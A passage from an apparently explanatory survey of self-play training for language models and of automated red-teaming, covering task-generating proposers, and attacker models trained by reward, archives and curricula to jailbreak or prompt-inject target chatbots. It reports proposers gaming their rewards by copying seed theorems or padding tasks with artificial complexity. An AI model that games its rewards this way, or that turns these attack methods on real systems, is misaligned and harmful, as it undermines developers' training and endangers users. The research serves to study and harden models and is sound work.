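| 0 | 0 | −0.8 | not possible | 0 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.775 | 0.25 | −0.125 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 7 | 0.125 | −0.575 | 0.25 | −0.875 |
| 8 | 0 | −0.8 | 0 | −1 |

In R-Zero, an attempt succeeds if it matches the most common answer, so at least one always does. The last column is for answers graded only as pass or fail. Language Self-Play is the only one of the four that gives the proposer its highest reward when the solver always fails.

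Kuba and colleagues apply this reward to ordinary instructions, such as questions and requests for text. A reward model, trained to predict what people prefer, scores the solver's answers. A further penalty keeps both roles close to the original model, which stops the proposer from writing meaningless strings. Even so, the paper's sample prompts drift towards impossible requests. After 500 iterations, one is a question about how Montessori classrooms differ from traditional ones. After 1,000, another is a request for a submarine that can dive to 100 metres using a single 12-litre scuba tank.

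Some of Kuba and colleagues' runs degenerated into what they call "adversarial nonsense". With one reward model, the solver learned to answer most requests in Python code, whether or not that helped. They therefore had the original model rate each exchange on a seven-point scale for the clarity of the instruction and the quality of the answer, and added this rating to both players' rewards. This meant the game was no longer zero-sum, and they found that training could continue more or less indefinitely.

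They tested the method on a small Llama model and had GPT-4o compare its answers with those of the untrained version. They assume that a model compared with itself would win a third of the time, with ties and losses equally likely. The model won 40.6 per cent of comparisons after self-play with the quality rating and 40.1 per cent after self-play without it. Ordinary reinforcement learning on an existing set of instructions did about as well (40.9 per cent). The rating mattered more when self-play started from the model that had already had this ordinary training. The win rate rose from 40.9 to 43.1 per cent with the rating and fell to 40.0 per cent without it.

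### Regret for prompts without a right answer

*Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts* (Ye, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) applies regret to the same kind of open-ended prompt. In its method, eva, the solver writes several answers to each prompt, and a reward model scores them. Eva estimates regret as the best score minus either the worst or the average score. A large gap suggests that the solver can do much better on the prompt than it often does.

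The proposer in eva does not learn from a reward, because Ye and colleagues expected direct training on regret to be unstable. It works in three steps:

1. Estimate the regret of every prompt in the current set.
2. Sample prompts, with higher-regret prompts more likely to be picked.
3. Rewrite the sampled prompts into new ones that go deeper or cover more ground.

On pass/fail tasks, the best score minus the average equals Absolute Zero's reward. If any attempt succeeds, the best score is 1 and the average is s, so the difference is 1 − s. If none succeeds, the difference is 0. *Absolute Zero* describes its aim as maximising learnability, but its reward also estimates regret. The reward is closely related to Maximum Monte Carlo from the maze experiments and has the same weakness on tasks that the solver has never solved.

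Ye and colleagues trained Google's Gemma 2 9B and tested it on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user prompts. Its win rate was 51.6 per cent after one round of preference training on 10,000 mostly human-written prompts. A second round on eva's rewritten prompts raised this to 60.1 per cent, about the same as a second round on new human prompts (59.8 per cent). Training again on the high-regret prompts without rewriting them gave only 55.3 per cent, so the rewriting accounted for much of the gain.

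The method for choosing which prompts to rewrite also mattered. Choosing at random gave 57.5 per cent, and favouring prompts with a small gap gave 52.3 per cent. Ye and colleagues also tried choosing by the variance of the scores, which Rutherford and colleagues had suggested for graded tasks. This gave 54.8 per cent, worse than choosing at random. The result is a little surprising, since variance and the gap between the best and worst scores both measure how much the answers differ, so the test is worth repeating before ruling out variance.

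### Learning to repair real software

The clearest evidence that self-written tasks can improve practical work comes from Wei and colleagues. They started with a version of the 32-billion-parameter Code World Model that had not yet been trained with reinforcement learning. Self-play raised its score by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and by 7.8 points on the 731 public problems of the harder SWE-Bench Pro. Throughout training, the self-play model scored higher than a comparison model trained on the same repositories with issue descriptions and tests that people had written or curated.

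When the prompt simply asked for a bug, the proposer tended to change a single line, for example setting a variable to 1 instead of 0, and the solver learned least from these bugs. It learned more when the proposer removed large pieces of code, and most when the proposer also undid old changes from the project's history. If the solver's repair failed the tests, the resulting code became a new bug for it to fix. These bugs resemble developers' mistakes more than deletions do.

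Wei and colleagues also tested whether the solver needs a continuing supply of new bugs. They trained one model only to repair valid, solvable bugs saved from earlier self-play runs, and it did worse than full self-play. Another model, trained only to plant bugs, got worse at fixing them. They conclude that the bugs have to evolve with the solver. However, the repair-only model had neither fresh bugs nor practice at planting them, and the comparison cannot show which mattered more.

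Including the solve rate in the reward barely improved the results. Wei and colleagues tried a reward that ignored the solver, giving 1 for any valid bug and −1 for any invalid one, and the results were nearly as good. They suspect that a single noisy number from a few attempts gives the proposer too little information about what made a bug hard.

*CompassPlay* (2026) contains similar evidence from a rerun of Absolute Zero with a 7-billion-parameter coding model. In one run, only the solver's successes earned reward. Average accuracy on three coding benchmarks still rose from 46.6 to 55.0 per cent, compared with 56.9 per cent when the proposer earned 1 − s. On five mathematics benchmarks, the run without a proposer reward did slightly better, at 48.0 against 47.7 per cent.

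Despite these results, the proposer may still need training. In both systems, the proposer and solver share a network, so training the solver also changes the proposer. When they are separate networks, the proposer changes only if it is trained itself. Yu and colleagues, who use separate networks, removed three parts of their system one at a time, and scores fell most when they stopped training the proposer.

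*SWE-growth* (2026), a more recent system for software agents, adds a teacher model and trains the student on gaps that the teacher's successes reveal. This resembles PAIRED's use of an antagonist, but the teacher does not have to be stronger overall. In one test on 688 tasks, the teacher solved 192 and the student improved from 195 to 208. The 208 included 25 that neither the teacher nor the original student had solved.

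### Why equal difficulty need not mean equal value

Suppose a solver is given two tasks, multiplying two long numbers and proving a theorem that needs an unfamiliar idea, and gets each right a quarter of the time. Every reward in the table gives the two tasks the same score, even though the second is much more useful to a developer who wants a better theorem prover. A better reward would measure how much training on a task improves the solver at the work the developer cares about.

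SOAR, a method that Sundaram and colleagues introduced in 2026, measures this directly. According to *CompassPlay*, it trains a copy of the solver on a group of new tasks, tests the copy on a set of reference problems, and gives every task in the group the reward

R = Acc(θ′, Q) − Acc(θ, Q).

Here Q is the reference set, θ is the current solver, θ′ is the copy after training, and Acc is the share of reference problems answered correctly. The drawback is the amount of computation required. In a reimplementation for *CompassPlay*, each step involved four groups of 64 tasks and 16 separate training runs, yet produced at most four different reward values for the 256 tasks. Twenty steps took 109 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour), and the solver's coding accuracy was lower at the end than at the start. This was a single run that differed from SOAR's original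 recipe in five ways, so it is more reliable evidence of how much computation SOAR needs than of how well it works.

CompassPlay, the method, estimates the same benefit without training a copy. During training, a network's loss measures how improbable it finds a correct solution, and the gradient of the loss shows how each of the network's internal numbers affects it. CompassPlay computes one gradient, g, for a correct solution to the new task, and another, g_ref, for the reference problems. A small training step on the new task would lower the loss on the reference problems by approximately

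η⟨g, g_ref⟩,

where η is the size of the step and ⟨g, g_ref⟩ is the inner product, found by multiplying the two gradients number by number and adding up the results. It is large when the gradients point the same way, but also when g is simply long. CompassPlay therefore divides by both lengths and rewards the proposer with the cosine of the angle between them:

r = ⟨g, g_ref⟩ / (‖g‖ ‖g_ref‖).

For example, a network with only two parameters might have a reference gradient of (1, 0), while one task has the gradient (0.8, 0.6) and another has (3, 4). The second task has the larger inner product with the reference gradient, 3 against 0.8, although most of its effect is in a direction that doesn't help with the reference problems. Ranking by cosine puts the first task ahead, 0.8 to 0.6. In single runs, using the cosine scored 2.3 points higher than using the inner product on coding and 3.0 points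 higher on mathematics.

CompassPlay still filters tasks by solve rate, since only those with 0 < s < 1 can earn the cosine reward. The coding experiments used a reference set of 32 mathematics problems with solutions, which the proposer never saw and the solver never trained on. Over three runs per method, average accuracy with CompassPlay was 1.5 points higher on coding and 2.7 points higher on mathematics than with Absolute Zero's reward.

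The mathematics result needs some care because the reference problems steer CompassPlay towards mathematics, while Absolute Zero's reward includes no such information. The scores also varied between runs by about as much as the gain. CompassPlay used more compute too, taking 95 GPU-hours for 200 steps against Absolute Zero's 71. When both methods had 69 GPU-hours, CompassPlay led by less than one point on both coding and mathematics, and at 40 GPU-hours Absolute Zero was ahead on both. So the gradient reward probably helps, but for coding the gain at equal compute is small.

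### Proposers that copy

The second set of experiments in *CompassPlay* used Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step of a proof. The proposer and solver were separate networks, and the aim was to prove as many of 3,323 theorems as possible. For each new task, the proposer received a theorem the solver had already proved, called the seed, and had to write a related theorem. There was no outside reference set, so the reference gradient came from the seed's proof.

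This let the proposer earn a high reward simply by copying the seed theorem, because the proof of a copy produces nearly the same gradient as the proof of the original. The proposer learned to do this, and by iteration 75, 96 per cent of the eligible tasks were close copies. In a closer check at iteration 39, 77.5 per cent differed from their seeds only in names and spacing. With the reward 1 − s, close copies fell below 1 per cent by iteration 40.

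The remedy was to multiply the cosine by a novelty factor, 1 − J. J is the number of distinct tokens (words and symbols) that the task and its seed share, divided by the number that appear in either. An exact copy has J = 1, so it gets no reward. With this factor, the copy rate stayed under 0.5 per cent from iteration 60 onwards. Novelty alone was not enough, since a proposer rewarded only for 1 − J led to fewer proofs than one rewarded for 1 − s.

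With the combined reward, the solver proved as many theorems in 93 iterations as it did with 1 − s in 150, using 2,787 GPU-hours instead of 4,652, or 40 per cent fewer. The difference in theorems proved after 150 iterations was much smaller, at 2,031 with the combined reward and 2,010 with 1 − s, from one run of each. Progress had slowed so much that the last 57 iterations with the combined reward added only about 20 theorems.

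### Proposers that add artificial complexity

A proposer can also make tasks harder without making them more useful. Yu and colleagues tracked R-Zero's questions during training and found that a score for the variety of word pairs fell from 35 to below 20 within 50 steps. The score later rose again only because the questions had become extremely long, and longer text contains more distinct pairs. The questions also became harder for a fixed model to answer, mainly because of their length.

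Yu and colleagues' own system, R-Few, includes up to five human-written examples in the proposer's prompt and trains the solver on a mixture of human and generated questions. Under R-Few, the generated questions kept a steady length and variety. An 8-billion-parameter model averaged 49.9 on nine benchmarks before training, 53.7 after R-Zero, and 56.7 after R-Few with 5 per cent of a 232,000-question dataset. A model trained on the whole dataset scored 56.0.

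Wei and colleagues give a more general reason for a proposer to keep using human material. A model that practises only with a Python interpreter could learn everything about Python but not the knowledge in real code bases. They also argue that a sufficiently capable proposer could keep the solver at the target solve rate without teaching it anything useful.

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, found that the problem becomes serious in long runs. They work with the same 3,323 Lean theorems and ask how many a model can eventually prove. Their method, Self-Guided Self-Play, gives three roles to copies of a 7-billion-parameter model. For every theorem that the solver has not yet proved, the proposer writes a simpler, related one. The solver makes eight attempts at each theorem, old or new. A third copy, the guide, is a judge that scores the new theorem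 for its relevance to the unsolved one and for clarity. The proposer's reward is

R = R_solve × R_guide.

R_solve is 1 − s, except that it is zero for tasks the solver never proves and for the easiest 30 per cent of the batch. Because the two parts are multiplied, a theorem of ideal difficulty still gets a low reward if the guide rates it irrelevant or convoluted. Bailey and colleagues developed the guide's instructions by hand. They read generated theorems, noted their flaws and instructed the guide to give theorems with those flaws lower scores.

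Without the guide, the proposer eventually produced far more theorems whose solve rates suggested that the solver could learn from them. But these theorems had long conclusions made of many clauses joined by "or". By the end, over 80 per cent of the generated theorems had conclusions of this form, compared with fewer than 10 per cent of the original theorems. Their average length approached ten times the original. The extra practice did not help the solver prove more of the target theorems.

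Bailey and colleagues compared the methods' long-run performance by fitting a curve to each one's progress and extrapolating. The estimated ceiling was 67.1 per cent of the target theorems with the guide and 65.5 per cent without it. They treat differences below 1.1 per cent with caution, so this difference is only just large enough to take seriously.

Tying each task to an unsolved theorem seems to matter more than the guide. Without the guide, the method still did substantially better than reinforcement learning on the target theorems alone. This advantage disappeared when the proposer also no longer received the unsolved theorems. Results fell in between with a proposer that received them but was never trained, because the solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem that proposer could write.

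The full method's estimated ceiling was 7 per cent higher than that of reinforcement learning alone. After 6.3 million attempted proofs, the 7-billion-parameter model had proved more of the target theorems than a related 671-billion-parameter model had in four attempts per theorem. The smaller model's total includes attempts at practice theorems and averages roughly 1,900 for every target theorem. The result shows that long self-play can make progress on a fixed list of hard problems, but it is weaker evidence of how the two models would compare on new ones.

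Chen and Li (2026) say in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* that earlier theorem-proving systems had also produced needlessly complicated theorems. They model theorems as points in a network and link theorems that any solver would find about equally hard. If the network is well enough connected and training generalises as they assume, a proposer that moves at random between linked theorems lets the number of theorems the solver can prove grow exponentially.

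Being able to prove many theorems may be worth little if they are all variations on the same piece of arithmetic. Chen and Li therefore also count the theorems within a few links of one the solver can prove. Two solvers that can each prove six theorems may differ widely on this count if one solver's theorems form a single cluster and the other's are spread over two. Chen and Li's improved proposer chooses tasks to increase this spread.

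### Solvers that lose variety

The proposer also depends on the solver's results varying between attempts at the same theorem. For example, two solvers might each succeed in half of their attempts at ten theorems. If the first succeeds half the time on every theorem, the proposer earns a reward for each one, which gives it information about which theorems to write. If the second always proves five and never proves the other five, every solve rate is 0 or 1, so the proposer earns nothing and gets no such information.

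Bailey and colleagues saw this happen when they trained the solver with CISPO, a widely used type of algorithm that compares attempts within a group. The solver's entropy, a measure of how varied its outputs are, fell quickly until the solver gave almost the same proof each time. Most solve rates moved to 0 or 1, the proposer stopped learning, and self-play did no better than CISPO without a proposer. Bailey and colleagues' preferred algorithm learns from correct proofs only when the solve rate is one half or less. With this algorithm, the solver's entropy remained stable and the proposer kept improving.

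Long tasks cause a similar shortage of signal, because an agent may fail every attempt even if it makes more progress on some than on others. Liu and colleagues therefore give partial credit. Their proposer explores an environment, such as a simulated household or a set of phone apps, then carries out a task itself, saving the state of the environment after each subtask. Like Alice's demonstrations, this proves that the task is possible. A solver that reaches the final state earns a reward of 1, and one that fails earns the fraction of the saved subtasks that it completed. The solver can then learn from a group of failed attempts, as long as some completed more subtasks than others.

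On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks across several apps, a 30-billion-parameter agent trained this way completed 59.7 per cent of tasks, compared with 51.9 per cent for the strongest rival self-play method that Liu and colleagues tested. Reinforcement learning on human-written tasks reached 62.7 per cent, but AppWorld's creators had spent five months producing the data.

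## Language models that write attacks on a target

Automated red-teaming searches for inputs that make a target model produce output that a judge marks as a violation. In its basic form, the target stays fixed during the search. Attackers that learn from rewards tend to repeat whatever worked first, much as CompassPlay's proposer came to copy its seed theorems. Developers learn little about other weaknesses from an attacker that keeps finding the same one, so much of the research since 2022 has tried to keep attacks varied.

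### The attacker's objective

The usual objective combines a reward for harmful responses with a penalty for drifting away from normal language. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, write it as

max over π of E[ R(y) − β D_KL( π(·|z) ‖ π_ref(·|z) ) ].

The attacker π receives an instruction z and writes a prompt x, and the target responds with y. R(y) is the judge's score for how unwanted the response is. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the attacker's choice of words differs from that of π_ref, an ordinary language model, and β sets how heavily this difference is penalized. Without the penalty, the attacker could end up writing gibberish that triggers bad responses but no user would type.

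Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, give the exact solution to this problem:

p(x) ∝ p_ref(x) · exp( r(x)/β ),

where p(x) is the probability that the ideal attacker writes the prompt x, p_ref(x) is the probability that the ordinary model writes it, and r(x) is the average score of the target's responses to it. Suppose two prompts are equally natural, but one scores 0.9 and the other 0.5. If β is 1, the ideal attacker writes the first about 1.5 times as often as the second. If β is 0.1, it writes the first about 55 times as often. A weaker penalty therefore brings more success and less variety.

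According to the formula, two prompts that are equally natural and equally effective should appear equally often, but trained attackers rarely achieve this. Reinforcement learning strengthens only the prompts the attacker has already tried, and Hong and colleagues point out that nothing in the objective rewards trying new ones.

### Half a million questions for a chatbot

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, were among the first to use one language model to attack another. Their target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, and they used Gopher as the attacker too. The attacker wrote questions that might open a conversation. A smaller version of Gopher, which they had trained to recognise offensive remarks in dialogue, judged the chatbot's replies. They compared four ways to produce the questions:

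1. In zero-shot generation, the attacker simply continued a numbered list of questions to ask someone.
2. In few-shot generation, the list already contained five of the zero-shot questions, mostly ones that had drawn offensive replies.
3. In supervised learning, the attacker trained to imitate the zero-shot questions that had drawn offensive replies.
4. In reinforcement learning, the attacker started from the supervised version and earned more reward the more certain the judge was that a reply was offensive, with a penalty for drift.

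The half a million zero-shot questions drew 18,444 offensive replies, a success rate of 3.7 per cent. Few-shot generation succeeded more often, with about the same variety. Supervised learning succeeded about as often as few-shot generation but with less variety. Reinforcement learning with the weakest penalty succeeded with more than 40 per cent of its questions, but the attacker kept repeating one successful pattern, and 78 per cent of its questions contained the word "invisible".

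The zero-shot questions were more useful for diagnosing the chatbot's faults, despite their low success rate. Perez and colleagues grouped the successful questions and found several distinct faults, such as going along with a question's dubious premise. They also traced one offensive joke to the chatbot's training data, which contained 546 copies that developers could delete. They consider the narrower attackers useful too, because a real adversary would also keep using whatever works.

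Reinforcement learning with a stronger penalty for drift produced questions about as difficult and varied as those that paid human adversaries wrote for an earlier dataset. But the human and automated questions exposed different failures. Of the 100 phrases most likely to appear in offensive replies to the automated questions, 37 did not appear in the human dataset.

Some of the other faults were simple enough for a program to check. In 1,709 replies to the zero-shot questions, the chatbot repeated at least 13 consecutive words from its training data. When the attacker wrote 100,000 questions asking for a phone number, 3,206 replies contained one, and some of the numbers belonged to real people.

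### Rewards for novelty

Hong and colleagues add a bonus for randomness and a reward for novelty to the attacker's objective. The novelty reward compares each new prompt with all the earlier ones. It compares their wording by counting the short sequences of words they share. To compare their meaning, it uses a separate model that turns each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A prompt becomes less novel each time the attacker uses it, which gives the attacker an incentive to try new ones.

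Hong and colleagues used a version of GPT-2 with 137 million parameters as the attacker. In one experiment, it added a few words to unfinished film reviews so that another copy of GPT-2 would continue them with toxic text. The novelty reward increased the variety of attacks without reducing their success. In a second experiment, with targets trained to follow instructions, the reward increased both variety and success. Hong and colleagues suggest that successful prompts were harder to find there, so the attacker benefited from exploring more widely.

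Simpler remedies worked less well than the novelty reward. Making the attacker choose its words more randomly increased variety much less. Raising β increased variety but made attacks succeed less often, and the randomness bonus had little effect by itself. Keeping a record of earlier attempts probably helps because an attacker can behave randomly and still choose from the same few prompts.

The method also found 196 prompts that drew toxic replies from Llama 2 chat, a model trained to avoid such replies. This count depends on an automatic judge, which seems to have made mistakes. For example, the judge gave an 85 per cent probability of toxicity to a muddled reply saying that a child cannot do anything for a parent. The true number is therefore probably lower than 196.

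In *DiveR-CT*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that the reward for new meanings becomes less effective as training goes on, because it averages similarity over the attacker's whole history. For example, if the attacker has made 1,000 attempts and finds a prompt whose average similarity to them is 0.2, using that prompt ten times raises the average only to about 0.21, so the prompt still looks novel. Zhao and colleagues instead compare each prompt with its nearest neighbours in the history. With ten neighbours, the repeated prompt would match ten exact copies of itself and get the lowest possible novelty reward.

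DiveR-CT also changes the attacker's reward for harm. Most methods reward the attacker for making a harmful response still more harmful, but a response that scores 0.96 is hardly more useful to a developer than one that scores 0.83, especially when the judge is imperfect. DiveR-CT only requires the average score to reach a threshold. It puts more weight on harm when the average is below the threshold and less when the threshold is met, which leaves more room to pursue variety. At similar success rates, its attacks were more varied than those from Hong and colleagues' method and more useful for training models to resist attacks.

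### Separating the goal from the attack

An attacker can also earn a novelty reward by rewording an old idea. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* tries to prevent this by setting a goal for each attack before the attacker starts. A language model writes thousands of goals or extracts them from earlier human-written attacks. It also writes a yes-or-no question for each goal, which a judge can use to decide whether an attack worked. If the goal of a prompt injection is to make an assistant recommend daily exercise, the judge checks whether the response does so. Goals do not need to be effective attacks, so an ordinary model can easily write a wide range of them.

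The attacker then makes several attempts at each goal, and its reward for an attempt is

R = R_success × R_example × R_style × R_length.

R_success comes from the judge. R_example keeps the first attempt close to a sample attack for the goal, so that attacks for different goals don't all become alike. R_style applies to later attempts and falls the more an attempt resembles the most similar earlier one. It ignores the part of each embedding that reflects the goal, so the attacker has to change its tactics, not just its topic. R_length penalises long prompts, because an attacker can make an old attack look new by adding irrelevant text. Because the parts are multiplied together, a very low score on one reduces the whole reward.

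The table gives results for attacks meant to make GPT-4 Turbo produce unsafe content. Success is the share of individual attempts that OpenAI's moderation model marked as successful. Variety is the average distance between the attacks' embeddings, and variety of style leaves out the part that reflects the goal.

| Attacker | Success per attempt | Variety | Variety of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, shown one example | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
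| Rewarded only for harm | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Novelty reward of Hong and colleagues | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Separate goals | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Separate goals, several attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Separate goals, several attempts, reward for style | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The attackers with separate goals were only somewhat less successful than the attacker rewarded only for harm, and their attacks were much more varied. However, they rarely achieved the goals they had been given. Judged by the yes-or-no question written for each goal, the version with one attempt per goal succeeded 15 per cent of the time, and the versions with several attempts succeeded only 3 per cent of the time. In this experiment the attackers also earned reward for any response that the moderation model classified as unsafe, and they mostly learned to elicit such responses instead.

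The approach worked better for prompt injection, where success was measured only by the question attached to each goal. Training raised the success rate per attempt from 2 per cent to between 32 and 42 per cent, with almost no loss of overall variety. The attacking models were trained to place injections in web pages, but the test placed them in the output of other tools.

In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker can learn to pursue goals it never saw in training. For each training goal, a large language model wrote specific examples, ways to disguise the request, and a rubric for the judge. The researchers used these to train an 8-billion-parameter model as an attacker, then gave it new goals from garak, an open-source tool for finding weaknesses in language models. It succeeded more often than the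 untrained model on these goals too. Garak's own detectors, which were not used in training, determined which attacks had worked, so the attacker could not have improved by learning to exploit them.

### An archive of attacks

Some methods search for attacks without training an attacker. PAIR (2023) has a language model revise a prompt over several rounds of conversation with the target. In Anthropic's automated system from 2026, agents carry out the search. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) note in *Climbing the Hill* that when each prompt is revised separately, every new attack needs its own search, which takes a lot of compute.

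Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, search for a whole collection of attacks at once. They sort prompts into a grid, or archive, with ten categories of risk along one side and ten styles of attack along the other. The risks include violence and self-harm, and the styles include role play and misspelling. Each of the 100 cells holds the most effective prompt found so far for its combination of risk and style. The search repeats four steps:

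1. Pick a prompt from the archive at random, and choose a different cell to improve, favouring cells whose current prompts are weak.
2. Have a language model rewrite the prompt to fit the new cell's risk, and then its style.
3. Discard the new prompt if it is too similar to the original.
4. Give the new prompt to the target, and have a judge compare the response with the target's response to the cell's current prompt. The prompt that drew the more unsafe response keeps the cell.

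The archive preserves variety because a prompt can replace only another prompt in the same cell. A very effective role-play prompt about fraud, for example, cannot replace a misspelled prompt about violence. The third step was still necessary, because without it many cells filled up with nearly the same prompt. A measure of shared wording rose from 0.42 to 0.79, although the share of prompts that succeeded also rose, from 92 to 99 per cent.

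The fourth step compares two responses because numerical scores caused problems. In his thesis, Samvelyan describes a version that used a safety classifier's score instead. The search found prompts that scored well on the classifier but did worse when GPT-4 judged them, and it stopped improving once the scores reached their maximum.

After 2,000 rounds, about 92 per cent of the prompts in the archive drew unsafe responses from Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B. The figure was 98 per cent for two less robust models, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. Almost every combination of risk and style therefore had at least one attack that worked. These percentages cover only the 100 prompts that the search kept, so they are not comparable with success rates per attempt.

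They also count any unsafe response as a success. Making the target do a specific harmful thing was much harder. Samvelyan and colleagues generated 1,000 prompts for the 100 harmful behaviours in JailbreakBench, a standard test, and allowed four responses to each prompt. The prompts succeeded on only seven behaviours according to the benchmark's own judge, and on 41 according to a different judge. PAIR, using the same model to write its prompts, succeeded on one and 11 behaviours respectively.

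Attacks on one risk helped the search find attacks on others. The method did worse when it wrote each prompt from scratch or rewrote prompts only within their own cells. Many prompts also worked on other models, but this depended on which model the search had targeted. With four responses allowed per prompt, 64 per cent of the prompts found against Llama 2 worked on Mistral, but only 1 per cent of those found against Mistral worked on Llama 2.

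### From game-playing agents to chatbots

Rainbow Teaming grew out of research on training environments for game-playing agents. MAESTRO, one of the methods in Samvelyan's thesis, extends unsupervised environment design to two-player games such as laser tag and car racing. A solver may struggle against a particular opponent only on a particular track, so choosing the hardest opponent and the hardest track separately can miss the hardest combination. MAESTRO keeps a collection of opponents and, for each opponent, a list of the levels on which the solver had high regret. It then trains the solver on the combinations with the most regret.

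MADRID uses regret to find weaknesses in an agent that has already finished training. Samvelyan and his co-authors applied it to TiZero, an advanced system for controlling a team in a football simulator. MADRID makes small changes to match situations and compares TiZero's play with that of several reference policies. It divides the pitch into 160 zones by ball position, and for each zone and reference policy, it keeps the situation where TiZero's regret is highest. In one of these situations, TiZero shot into its own goal. In another, a slow opponent ran past three of its defenders and scored.

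Samvelyan writes that MADRID directly inspired Rainbow Teaming. Rainbow Teaming replaced MADRID's match situations with prompts, its zones on the pitch with categories of risk and style, and its calculation of regret with a judge's comparison of two responses.

Samvelyan and colleagues also used the same search to find ordinary mistakes, in this case trivia questions that Llama 2-chat 7B answered incorrectly. They sorted the questions by topic, length and question word, and compared the model's answers with those of the larger Llama 2-chat 70B. Like PAIRED's antagonist, the larger model showed that a question was answerable by answering it correctly. The search filled 97 per cent of the archive, while a version that wrote every question from scratch filled 90 per cent. With the larger model as a reference, a method built to find attacks could produce the kind of question that a proposer might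 write for a solver.

### Attacking a repaired model again

Samvelyan and colleagues also used their prompts to make Llama 2-chat 7B more resistant to attack. They ran the search 15 times to collect 1,500 prompts, and had a larger Llama model write safe refusals to 1,200 of them. They then trained the target further on these refusals (fine-tuning). On the 300 prompts they had held back, the attack success rate per prompt fell from 92 to 0.3 per cent. The model's scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge fell by less than one percentage point.

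The fine-tuning looked much less effective when Samvelyan and colleagues ran Rainbow Teaming again on the fine-tuned model, because 39 per cent of the prompts in the final archive succeeded. The held-back prompts had come from searches against the original model and probably resembled the prompts used for fine-tuning, whereas the new search could adapt to the fine-tuned model and find its remaining weaknesses. The researchers expect that repeating the cycle of attack and fine-tuning would make the model more robust.

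### Making old attacks stop working

Yun and colleagues use such a cycle to make the attacker's prompts more varied. They start with a GFlowNet, a type of training that aims to produce each prompt at the frequency set by a target formula, instead of always favouring the highest score. When earlier researchers used GFlowNets against fixed targets, the attackers still settled on a few easy weaknesses. Their prompts scored as varied on the usual measures because the wording differed, but many were requests for the same kind of private information.

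Yun and colleagues' method, Active Attacks, has three steps:

1. Train the attacker against the target and save the prompts that succeed.
2. Fine-tune the target to refuse all the prompts saved so far.
3. Reset the attacker to its original state and begin again.

Once the target refuses the easy attacks, they no longer earn reward, so the attacker has to look for harder ones. Resetting the attacker also stops it from returning to attacks it learned in earlier rounds. The result is a curriculum of rising difficulty, like PAIRED's. By the fifth round, the variety of attacks had stopped increasing. Yun and colleagues then used the prompts from all the rounds to train a final attacker and a final target.

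Yun and colleagues trained one copy of a target model to refuse attacks from the ordinary GFlowNet and another to refuse attacks from Active Attacks, then swapped the attackers. Active Attacks succeeded in 31.28 per cent of its attempts on the first copy, while the ordinary GFlowNet succeeded in only 0.07 per cent on the second. They describe this as an improvement of more than 400 times, but the ratio is so large mainly because 0.07 is so small. The 31.28 per cent success rate against a defence based on the best earlier method is more informative.

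Active Attacks also tested four target models, with between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, against attacks from all the methods it compared. Targets trained on prompts from Active Attacks resisted 99.71 per cent of these attacks on average, compared with 91.00 per cent for targets trained on prompts from the ordinary GFlowNet and 82.86 per cent for targets trained on prompts from an attacker with a novelty reward. But the attackers had not trained against the final, repaired models, and a new attacker that did so might succeed more often. The 99.71 per cent is therefore more comparable to Rainbow Teaming's result on held-back prompts than to its result after a new search.

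The extra rounds of fine-tuning added 1 hour and 18 minutes, or roughly 6 per cent, to a training run of about 22 and a half hours. One repaired model did about as well as the original on six general tests, although such tests do not measure how often a model refuses harmless requests. Prompts found by attacking a model with 1.5 billion parameters were also useful for repairing much larger ones. After training on these prompts, models with up to 70 billion parameters resisted more than 97 per cent of attacks.

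### Attackers that need a curriculum

Training against a more robust target encourages an attacker to explore only if the attacker still succeeds occasionally. Yin and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write prompt injections against two versions of GPT-5.6, called Luna and Terra. When they trained it directly against either one, every attempt failed, so the attacker learned nothing.

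The algorithm that trains these attackers compares several attempts at the same test case, as the usual algorithms for solvers do. An attacker therefore learns nothing from a target it always defeats or never defeats. For the attacker, the target's robustness is the equivalent of task difficulty for a solver.

Yin and colleagues deal with this by training the attacker against a series of increasingly robust targets. Before each stage, they test the current attacker on the available targets without training it, and choose the most robust one that it can sometimes defeat. The training algorithm and test cases stay the same. They use AgentDyn, a benchmark with 560 injection cases in three areas: the coding site GitHub, shopping and daily life. They train the attacker only on the GitHub cases, but the results in the table cover all three areas.

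| Targets in training, in order | Tested on | Success per attempt | Success per case within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | Luna | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Luna | Luna | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna | Luna | 66.3% | 87.5% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna, Terra | Luna | 69.6% | 93.8% |
| Terra | Terra | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5-nano, Terra | Terra | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna, Terra | Terra | 18.3% | 45.0% |

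Training an attacker on progressively stronger targets fails if the steps between them are too large. After the attacker learned to defeat GPT-4o-mini, almost none of its attacks worked on Luna, so it soon stopped improving again. It had to train against GPT-5-nano before Luna, and against Luna before Terra. An earlier method that trains against a weak and a strong target at the same time also had no success against Luna or Terra.

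When trained directly against Terra, this attacker had a success rate of zero. With a better choice of practice targets, the same small model succeeded within ten attempts in 45 per cent of cases. A developer who saw only the first result might wrongly conclude that Terra was secure.

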